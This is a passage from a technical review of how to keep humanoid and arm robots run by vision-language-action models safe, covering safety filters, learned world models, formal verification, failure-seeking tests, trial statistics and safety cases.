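Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, used an approach that suits unfamiliar tools. Their software starts with a box around the held object, enlarges it to allow for slipping, and removes the parts that the sensors show to be empty. In similar simulated tests, collisions occurred in 76.9% of episodes without a filter, 23.3% with a filter that left out the held object, and 8.8% with one that included it.

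If the gripper is 0.4 metres from the person when it picks up the rod, h drops at once from 0.1 to −0.05, although nothing has moved. Zhen and colleagues therefore give no guarantee across the moment of grasping. The filter's condition still helps the robot recover, because it now requires h to rise by at least 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 metres per second, so the robot must back away at least that fast.

Both filters add an object's shape only when the robot grasps it, so neither would account for a box the robot pushes with its forearm or a bag hooked over its foot.

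### What filters cost in task success

Four projects from 2026 put barrier filters on π0.5 in simulation.

| Filter | Obstacles | Violations, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhen and colleagues | Still | 78.8% → 2.6% | 58.6% → 60.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
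| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |

The third row comes from Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. The fourth averages four groups of tasks from Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Your Model Already Knows*. Each project defined a violation differently, so the rows are not a ranking. Agarwal, for example, counted any disturbance of the hazard by more than a millimetre.

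On average, the filters hardly changed the number of tasks completed, partly because a collision can itself ruin a task, but there were losses in some tests. When the tasks varied which object to pick up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%. After the filter pushed the arm off its path, the VLA sometimes reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

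One cause is that a VLA plans several actions at a time and gets no information about the filter's corrections until its next plan. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that corrects all the planned actions together, so that the arm steers around a bottle while still making progress.

There is less evidence from real robots. On a small arm, Agarwal's filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 runs to 3, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. Wilkinson and colleagues' arm moved a banana to a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. Neither experiment involved using a part for a new purpose.

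These filters also exempt objects the robot must touch to do its task, since otherwise it could never pick anything up. Park and colleagues identify the exempt object from the VLA's internal attention, which shows what the VLA is about to approach. This is quick and adapts to new situations, but if the VLA is about to push a glass aside, the filter could treat the glass as the target and stop protecting it. None of the four filters limits how hard the robot presses on the exempt object, so a humanoid would still need a force limit to keep it from slamming a drawer with its hip.

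A filter can be more specific about which contact it permits. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person remotely operates a Unitree G1 in front of two wall-mounted switches, and the filter adjusts its limits to the switch the person has selected. A simulated version also specifies which parts may touch which regions, and restricts the direction of movement in each phase of the task. This would prevent many unplanned uses, but somebody has to write the permissions for each task.

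### Reachability and learned world models

The barrier in the worked example assumes that the gripper immediately reaches whatever speed the filter commands. A heavy arm cannot. Reachability analysis accounts for this by calculating which states lead to failure whatever the robot does next. It uses the equation

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the current state, a is an action and f(s, a) is the state that follows. The margin ℓ(s) is negative if the failure has already happened. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always takes the safest action. When V(s) is negative, failure is inevitable even if it hasn't happened yet.

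For example, an arm moves a mug towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second each second. It needs 1² / (2 × 2), or 0.25 metres, to stop. When the mug is 0.2 metres from the wall, ℓ is 0.2 but V is −0.05, so the mug will hit it.

Solving the equation exactly is practical only for simple systems. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁸ cells. Many hazards also have no convenient formula for ℓ. For example, it is hard to write down which positions and forces make an open bag of sweets spill.

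Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, dealt with both problems by using a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state.
2. The world model learns from recordings how each action changes the latent state. For the bag, the team used 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets.
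3. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a spill, and its output takes the place of ℓ.
4. Reinforcement learning estimates V inside the world model's predictions, along with the safest action from each state.

While the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of the policy's next action. If V stays above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned.

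The team tested the filter on a real arm with a policy that tended to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, with 15 runs in each condition, and three of the four remaining spills were of a single sweet. It did not interfere with a second policy that already lifted the bag well. It also worked on bags of a different colour, but it failed on two of the three kinds of bag made of stiffer material, probably because the world model had never learned how they move.

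This is a serious weakness when limiting repurposing, because a new use of a part is likely to fall outside the recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example of an unfamiliar situation in which a world model predicted that the robot would go straight from a failure to a safe position. Such a prediction can lead the filter to rate a dangerous action as safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This can help once a new use is under way, but not in its first moments.

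The encoder can also discard information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, and the filter then treats them alike. For example, bleach and water in similar bottles could share a latent state if the encoder ignored the label.

Learned filters can also interfere with the task. In another test with a bag, reported in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented the spill but also stopped the policy from lifting the bag. The paper proposes training the margin to change gradually, so that the filter can make small corrections earlier. *AnySafe* (2025) makes filters easier to adapt by letting a user specify a forbidden outcome with an example image. Nakamura and colleagues state that their method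 currently has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong.

### Filters that use what a camera recognises

Some hazards are easy to express as a barrier once the robot has recognised an object. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that takes the name of the held object and a labelled map of the scene. A language model, GPT-4o, lists places to avoid and objects to approach slowly, and specifies whether the gripper may tilt. If the robot holds a cup of water, for example, the filter keeps the cup upright and out of the space above a laptop.

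The filter can be made more cautious by reducing how fast it lets h fall. In one demonstration, the researchers cut the permitted rate to a quarter. In the example with the person half a metre away, the same cut would lower α from 2 to 0.5 per second and the speed cap from 0.4 to 0.1 metres per second. A robot carrying a knife or hot soup could use the lower value.

The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm that people controlled remotely, and measured how much of the time the arm was breaking a rule.

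| Held object and surroundings | No filter | Collisions only | With recognised hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water near a laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle near balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife near balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The zeros show that the robot obeyed the rules on its list, not that the list was right. On a test set of more than 50 rules, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones when asked about one pair of objects at a time, but 40% of the rules it proposed were not on the researchers' list. The filter also needed the held object's shape in advance, so it would not solve the problem of the rod.

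Recognition can be slow as well as wrong. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose vision-language model adjusts how strict the safety filter is without slowing it down. The model can tighten the filter's limit, but a cap based on distance and speed restricts how far the model can loosen it. This is a sensible way to use a model's judgement, because a late or mistaken estimate cannot let the robot take more risk than its physical situation allows.

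### Guardrails for planners

A filter on movements may act too late if the plan itself is unsafe. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans of a robot run by a language model. A designer writes the safety rules beforehand. One module translates the rules into requirements for the current scene, and another produces a plan that complies with them.

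In Grover's simpler remedy, the software shows the model the camera images before the first motion and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions and flagged none of 15 harmless ones. With only 15 harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%. The check also relies on the same model that attempted the harm, although with a better question.

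Like any check on a written plan or instruction, both guardrails would miss a hip push that a lower-level policy chooses later.

### Late sensing

A barrier calculation is only as accurate as its latest measurement. Suppose the person in the worked example has stepped 16 centimetres closer since the last camera image and then stopped. The true distance is now 0.34 metres, so the correct cap is 0.08 metres per second, but the filter still allows 0.4 metres per second.

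Agarwal tested this by moving a hazard away from the position stored in the filter. The filter kept 82% of its benefit when the hazard was 2.5 centimetres away, but only 28% at 5 centimetres. In Park and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles, a filter that located the obstacles only at the start of each run reduced collisions from 76% to 71%, while one that updated their positions at every step reduced them to 27%. Wilkinson and colleagues add that even with perfect sensing, a robot may be unable to get out of the way of a fast enough obstacle.

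Predicting what comes next can give a guard some extra time to react. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a guard that also uses predicted camera images to judge the policy's commands. In trials on a real arm with staged hazards, such as a bottle that could topple, the guard made the robot retreat 1.9 times per trial on average and added 2.6 seconds, and there were no protective stops.

### Conflicting limits

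Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. A robot that must stay at least 0.3 metres from both people and hot oil may have a person 0.25 metres away on one side and a pan of hot oil 0.25 metres away on the other. Moving away from one brings it closer to the other.

Filters handle this in very different ways. Zhen and colleagues let the filter break its limits slightly, at a high penalty in the calculation. But one allowance covers all obstacles, so a limit protecting a person would loosen as much as one protecting a bowl. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command, which was acceptable for an experiment but would remove the protection in the tightest situations.

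Stopping is not always the best response to a rejected command either. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several responses. Holding still was no safer than retreating, and its task success was up to 30 percentage points lower. Making the smallest possible correction left substantially more of the hazard in place. The choice of response had much more effect than the exact form of the safety rule.

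### Robots that fall when they stop

An emergency stop can lock the joints of an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid falls over if it loses power. A 61-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release up to about 540 joules in a fall, roughly 30 times the energy of the falling pot in the earlier example. A humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to keep the motors powered and move the robot into a stable stance, so the balance controller has to keep working during the emergency.

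Precise barriers are also hard to enforce while a robot keeps its balance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a set of three trials on a real humanoid in which the barrier failed every time, and the modelled shapes of the hand and the obstacle overlapped by up to 8 centimetres. With a better value for one tuning parameter, the filter kept the hand clear. The right allowance for such errors could change when the robot lifts a foot or leans into a push, so adding 8 centimetres to every minimum distance might not always be right.

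The conflict is worst when the robot is using a foot as a hand. To stop safely, it has to put the foot down, but a person may be standing where the foot would land. If the filter blocks the step, the robot may fall on the person instead.

A maker could avoid this by forbidding the robot to lift a foot for such jobs while anyone is close. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and needs a second to put its foot down, the clear distance would be about 3.3 metres, which is its height plus the 1.6 metres a person can walk in that second. Few kitchens have that much room, so with someone nearby the robot would have to set down the dishes and open the dishwasher by hand.

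## Testing and proving that the limits hold

A robot can hurt someone even when its filter works exactly as specified. Engineers therefore have to check separately whether a limit is the right one, whether the component meant to enforce it does so, and whether the whole robot stays within it.

Suppose a humanoid may press on a person's hand with at most 140 newtons. If it presses with the edge of a dustpan, that limit is too high, however well the robot obeys it. If a bug lets some commands through unchecked, the enforcing component has failed. In the earlier rod example, the limit was sensible and the filter calculated correctly, but the robot came too close because the filter did not account for the rod.

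Proofs can establish whether a component imposes a limit, but the main evidence about the whole robot comes from tests. Whether the limit is right depends on injury data and on someone having thought of the hazard. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARGOS* that traditional hazard analysis works through a finite list of functions, while general-purpose robots take open-ended instructions. Their software generates safety requirements by combining possible situations with the robot's abilities. It identified a larger number of rare risks than the methods they compared it with, but it can still miss some.

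### Why nobody can yet prove a VLA safe

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. For a neural network N, the software asks whether there is any input x for which

P(x) and Q(N(x))

are both true. P describes a situation, such as an obstacle 20 centimetres ahead, and Q describes a bad output, such as "drive forward". If no such x exists, the network never drives forward in that situation.

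Many verifiers send a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them, the output is always 0. But a simple verifier that treats the neurons as unrelated can only bound the output between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5.

Better verifiers keep track of how neurons are related and need fewer splits, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. Splitting the range of each of 11 distance readings in half gives 2,048 cases. Doing the same for 150,000 values in a camera image gives so many cases that their number has more than 45,000 digits.

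Current work confirms that large VLAs cannot yet be verified. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The largest network in the July 2026 competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while VLAs often have billions. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark, which are related in design to those in VLAs, had fewer than 80,000. Verification tools may improve quickly, since the one that came second was written in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8.

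A VLA is hard to verify not only because of its size but also because its input is pixels, and nobody can write a formula that identifies every image showing fingers on the edge of a drawer. A robot's movements also change what it sees next. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that a proof about this loop requires every component in it to be open to analysis. Researchers have made most progress with controllers that receive a few numbers, such as position and velocity. The paper replaces the camera with a neural network that predicts images, so how well the proof applies to a real robot depends on how accurate those predictions are.

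### Proving a small component instead

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the final decision to a small component. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's policy in two. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes those numbers and readings from safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and selects the movement.

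The researchers then checked the tiny network for every possible list from the large model. Where the check succeeds, the safety property holds even if the large model has completely misread the scene. With a VLA as the large model, verification covered 91.2% of the possible inputs in an indoor navigation task and took about 45 minutes. While the robot runs, a shield checks movements in the remaining 8.8% and replaces unsafe ones.

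In simulation, the shield eliminated violations but reduced the VLA version's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a real wheeled robot, a related policy collided in 5 of 18 runs without the shield and in none with it. The policy reached its goal equally often with and without the shield.

The guarantee is statistical, and the target is for no more than 0.5% of the "safe" region to be mislabeled. It covers only what the safety sensors measure, so it cannot prevent a robot from leaving a glass at the edge of a table. The robots in these experiments only drove or walked around, which is much simpler than using an arm or a hip on objects.

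A simple rule-based monitor is easier still to verify. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents one written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The monitor rates the risk at one of four levels, based on the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It then lets the robot continue, slows it, or stops it in one of two ways. The proofs show that the robot continues at full speed only when the rated risk is "safe", and that the monitor always picks the mildest response its policy allows.

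These theorems hold for any thresholds, including bad ones. If someone entered a stopping distance of zero, the proof would remain valid but the monitor would be useless. The proof also doesn't cover sensor readings, so an unmodelled rod would cause errors in this monitor just as it did in the earlier filter. Rashid has not yet run the monitor on a physical robot.

### What a proof about contact assumes

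A proof that covers a moving arm and a moving person needs many more assumptions. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a shield that permits contact but limits its energy. In every control cycle, the software works through four steps:

1. It takes the robot's next small movement and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end.
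2. It calculates every place that each part of the robot and of the person could reach in that time.
3. If any of these regions overlap, it checks whether the robot could trap the person against something.
4. It checks that the robot's kinetic energy is below the limit for that body part, that shape of robot surface and that type of contact.

The robot makes a movement only if the movement passes verification. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop.

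The guarantee depends on the assumptions in the table, and a new use could break most of them.

| | What the proof assumes | How a new use could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The system measures the person's pose with a known maximum error and delay | A box that the robot is pushing hides someone's hand |
| Robot's shape | The software knows the outline of every link and the sharpest shape on it | The robot picks up a dustpan |
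| Surroundings | The software has a fixed outline of everything that could trap a person | The robot pushes a table towards a wall |
| Mass | The software knows the mass of every moving part | The robot hooks a full bucket over its forearm |
| Motor response | The joints follow commands within a known error | The bucket makes the arm slower to brake |
| People | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second or moves into a painful contact | Someone grabs at a pot the robot has pinned with its hip |

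The energy limit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the contact surface. For a trapped hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.49 joules from a blunt surface but only 0.02 from an edge. Their arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point where they measured it, so it may move at up to 0.48 metres per second with a blunt tool and 0.10 with an edge. If it picked up a dustpan while the software still listed a blunt gripper, the shield would allow nearly 25 times the energy limit for an edge.

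The proven shield slows the robot only slightly. In simulations with recorded movements of people working, the arm covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered with no shield, compared with 59.2% under a method that always stopped it before contact.

### Measuring the force of a real contact

Someone still has to check that the real arm behaves as the proof assumes. Thumm and colleagues drove their robot arm into a commercial measuring device with springs that imitate different body parts. They converted each energy limit into a force limit with the spring formula from the earlier collision calculation. With that calculation's hand stiffness, 0.49 joules gives 271 newtons and 0.02 joules gives 55. They tested each of four tool shapes five times against each of five simulated body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

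In a separate test, the arm struck pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, which stood in for a person who is free to move. The energy transferred, calculated from how high the pendulums swung, also stayed within the limits.

The force tests checked the energy calculation and the motors, but not the tracking of people, because the researchers entered the body part's position by hand. The tests also could not show that the limits were right. The limits for sharp shapes, for example, assume that human skin resembles dew claws, the small claws higher up on some animals' feet.

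When the end effector changes, an engineer has to remeasure whatever the new tool affects:

- the force and pressure at its sharpest accessible edge
- the arm's effective mass and stopping distance with the tool attached
- the places where the tool could trap a finger against the arm, a table or a wall
- the response of any force sensor, since a sensor in the wrist also carries the tool's weight

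Testing the 500 household objects in the earlier example would take 12,500 measurements, at 25 per object. It would be more practical to test a few standard shapes at several masses and treat every unfamiliar object as having the sharpest shape and the greatest mass it could plausibly have. A new contact surface on the robot itself, such as a hip, needs its own measurements, because the force also depends on how the rest of the body moves.

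### Searching for the worst case

To test a whole robot with a VLA, engineers can search for counterexamples, situations where the robot breaks a limit. They describe each test scene by a list of numbers θ, such as a drawer's height and stiffness and the position of a dummy hand. A simulator runs the scene and calculates ρ(θ), the smallest safety margin during the run. An optimiser then changes θ to make ρ(θ) as small as possible, and any scene with a negative ρ(θ) is a counterexample.

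In an invented example, a humanoid with full hands shuts a drawer with its hip and presses a dummy hand with 60 newtons, 80 below the limit. An optimiser searching for failures makes the drawer stiffer, and the margin falls to 30 newtons. It then moves the hand towards the corner, and the force exceeds the limit by 15 newtons. If such situations made up one in 10,000 possible scenes, 300 random tests would have only a 3% chance of including one.

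Guided searches find more failures. *FATE-VLA* (2026) reports that VLA failures cluster, and that a search that learned to predict them increased the failure rate in tests of four models by up to 29.7% over random testing. In *VLAMotor* (2026), generated tests made three VLAs fail in 1,108 of 1,200 cases. This figure measures how well the search works and is a poor guide to how often the robot would fail in ordinary use. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies friction, mass, obstacles, placement and four other factors, and concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure.

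To test safety, the optimiser should minimise the safety margin rather than the success rate. *SafeManip* (2026) checked seven robot policies against rules about the order and timing of events. The most capable policies were often the least safe per opportunity, and some completed the task in unsafe ways that a success score would still have counted as successes.

Testers can aim the search at repurposing by taking away the normal tool, blocking the normal route, filling the robot's hands or jamming its gripper, much as RoboWits blocks the obvious solution. They can then place a dummy hand, a glass or a puddle of solvent near the surfaces the robot might use instead. The simulator should record which surfaces touch, so that testers can find the runs where the robot used a part in a new way. Without that record, the optimiser may produce only ordinary gripper collisions.

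If a search in simulation finds no violations of the limits, the limits may still fail in scenes it didn't cover, and any violation it does find may be due to a simulator bug. Testers should therefore repeat the worst cases on a real robot, with dummies in place of people.

### Testing in generated video

Conventional simulators need a model of every object, which makes cluttered kitchens laborious to build. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) instead used Google's video generator Veo 2, which they trained further on robot recordings to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movement, and the generator then predicts the images that would follow.

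The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The video simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. They then edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best version, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. Rankings were less reliable when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, partly because every version did badly.

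The simulator also exposed unsafe behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers staged the scenes with real props.

Video could show that a robot will use its hip on a drawer, but not whether it would crush a finger, because the images contain no force readings. This simulator is also weakest at modelling contact, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during a grasp. Each test lasted only eight seconds, too short for many situations in which a robot tries one method, fails and improvises another.

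### Predicting failure without running the robot

A cheaper method makes no attempt to simulate movement. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited photographs from a robot's cameras to change the lighting, add a person or raise the table. They measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image was from those of its training images. Images beyond a set distance counted as anomalies, and the predicted success rate was simply

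1 − the share of anomalies

They set the distance so that this formula gave the right answer, about 65%, under normal conditions. Across 12 changed conditions and more than 500 real trials, the average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Each condition had only about 20 trials, so some of that error is noise in the real results. The method correctly predicted that raising the table by a few centimetres would lower the success rate far more than having a person nearby. In the real trials, the higher table cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%.

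The method cannot detect changes that leave the image the same, such as a heavier object. An anomaly shows only that the scene is unfamiliar to the policy, not what the robot will do, which might be to freeze, miss the object or push it with an elbow. For repurposing, the method is most useful for choosing which scenes to test properly.

### What 300 clean trials show

If a robot fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

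p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, this upper bound is just under 1%; a single failure raises it to about 1.6%. *Physical AI* gives bounds of 5.8% for 50 failure-free trials and 13.9% for 20, so the 18 collision-free runs by Corsi and colleagues are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

Trials on one robot are often not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) notes that each job in a continuous run depends on the state the previous jobs left, so treating jobs as separate trials exaggerates the evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) states that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials. If the 300 trials used only ten tools, the bound for a new tool is about 26%.

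The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, and repurposing mostly occurs in rare situations. In the invented fleet described earlier, robots tried something unplanned in 0.5% of tasks. At that rate, 300 ordinary tasks would include one or two unplanned uses on average, with a 22% chance of none. Even if half of all unplanned uses caused harm, the robot would still have a 47% chance of completing all 300 tasks without a harmful one.

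Testing 300 scenes with the normal method blocked gives much better evidence. If none produces a failure, the failure rate in such scenes is below about 1%. But the fleet does 50,000 tasks a day, and the normal method is blocked in 500 of them, so the fleet could still have up to five failures a day. This estimate assumes that the test scenes resemble those in people's homes.

Safety engineers usually need far lower failure rates. ISO 10218 normally requires a Class II robot's safety functions to be so reliable that demonstrating it by trials alone would take about 6.8 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 robots running continuously for nine months.

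An update to the policy resets the trial count to zero, because the old trials tested a different policy. Even a small change could lead the robot to use its forearm instead of its gripper. The filter's proof still holds if the filter is unchanged, but the new policy may take the robot into situations where the proof's assumptions are false. Testers can save some effort by rerunning the worst scenes from earlier searches first. They should record the margin as well as pass or fail, since a push of 138 newtons against a limit of 140 counts as a pass but is close enough to the limit to be a warning.

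### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given place. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers keep each case up to date until they retire the system.

For a humanoid that puts dishes away, the main claim might be that neither the robot nor anything it holds will press on a person hard enough to injure them. The argument would divide this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

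| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The contact limits are low enough | Tests on volunteers, injury data | Children, faces and sharp edges |
| The filter imposes the limits | Mathematical proof | Wrong inputs or thresholds |
| The sensors locate people and tools accurately enough | Tests with known positions, covered views and unfamiliar objects | Objects unlike those tested |
| The robot's contacts match the calculation | Force measurements | New surfaces, postures and loads |
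| Blocked or unusual tasks do not lead to harmful contact | Counterexample search, repeated on hardware | Scenes the search did not include |
| Injuries are rare in ordinary use | Trials and records from working robots | Rare events, software updates |

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that such a claim must specify the robot's body, gripper, sensors, workspace and types of object, and that engineers must revalidate it when the body changes. A robot arguably changes its body when it picks up a mop, which it can do in the middle of a task. The case therefore also needs evidence that the robot will detect when it is outside the tested conditions, and will then slow down, put the object down or ask for help.

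The argument would be weakest where it depends on someone having foreseen the harm. If nobody considered that the robot might block a fire exit, the force measurements and the proof could be correct, and all 300 trials could pass, while the robot still pushed boxes against the door. Reports of near misses from working robots can gradually fill such gaps, but only if they record which surface the robot used and what task it was attempting.
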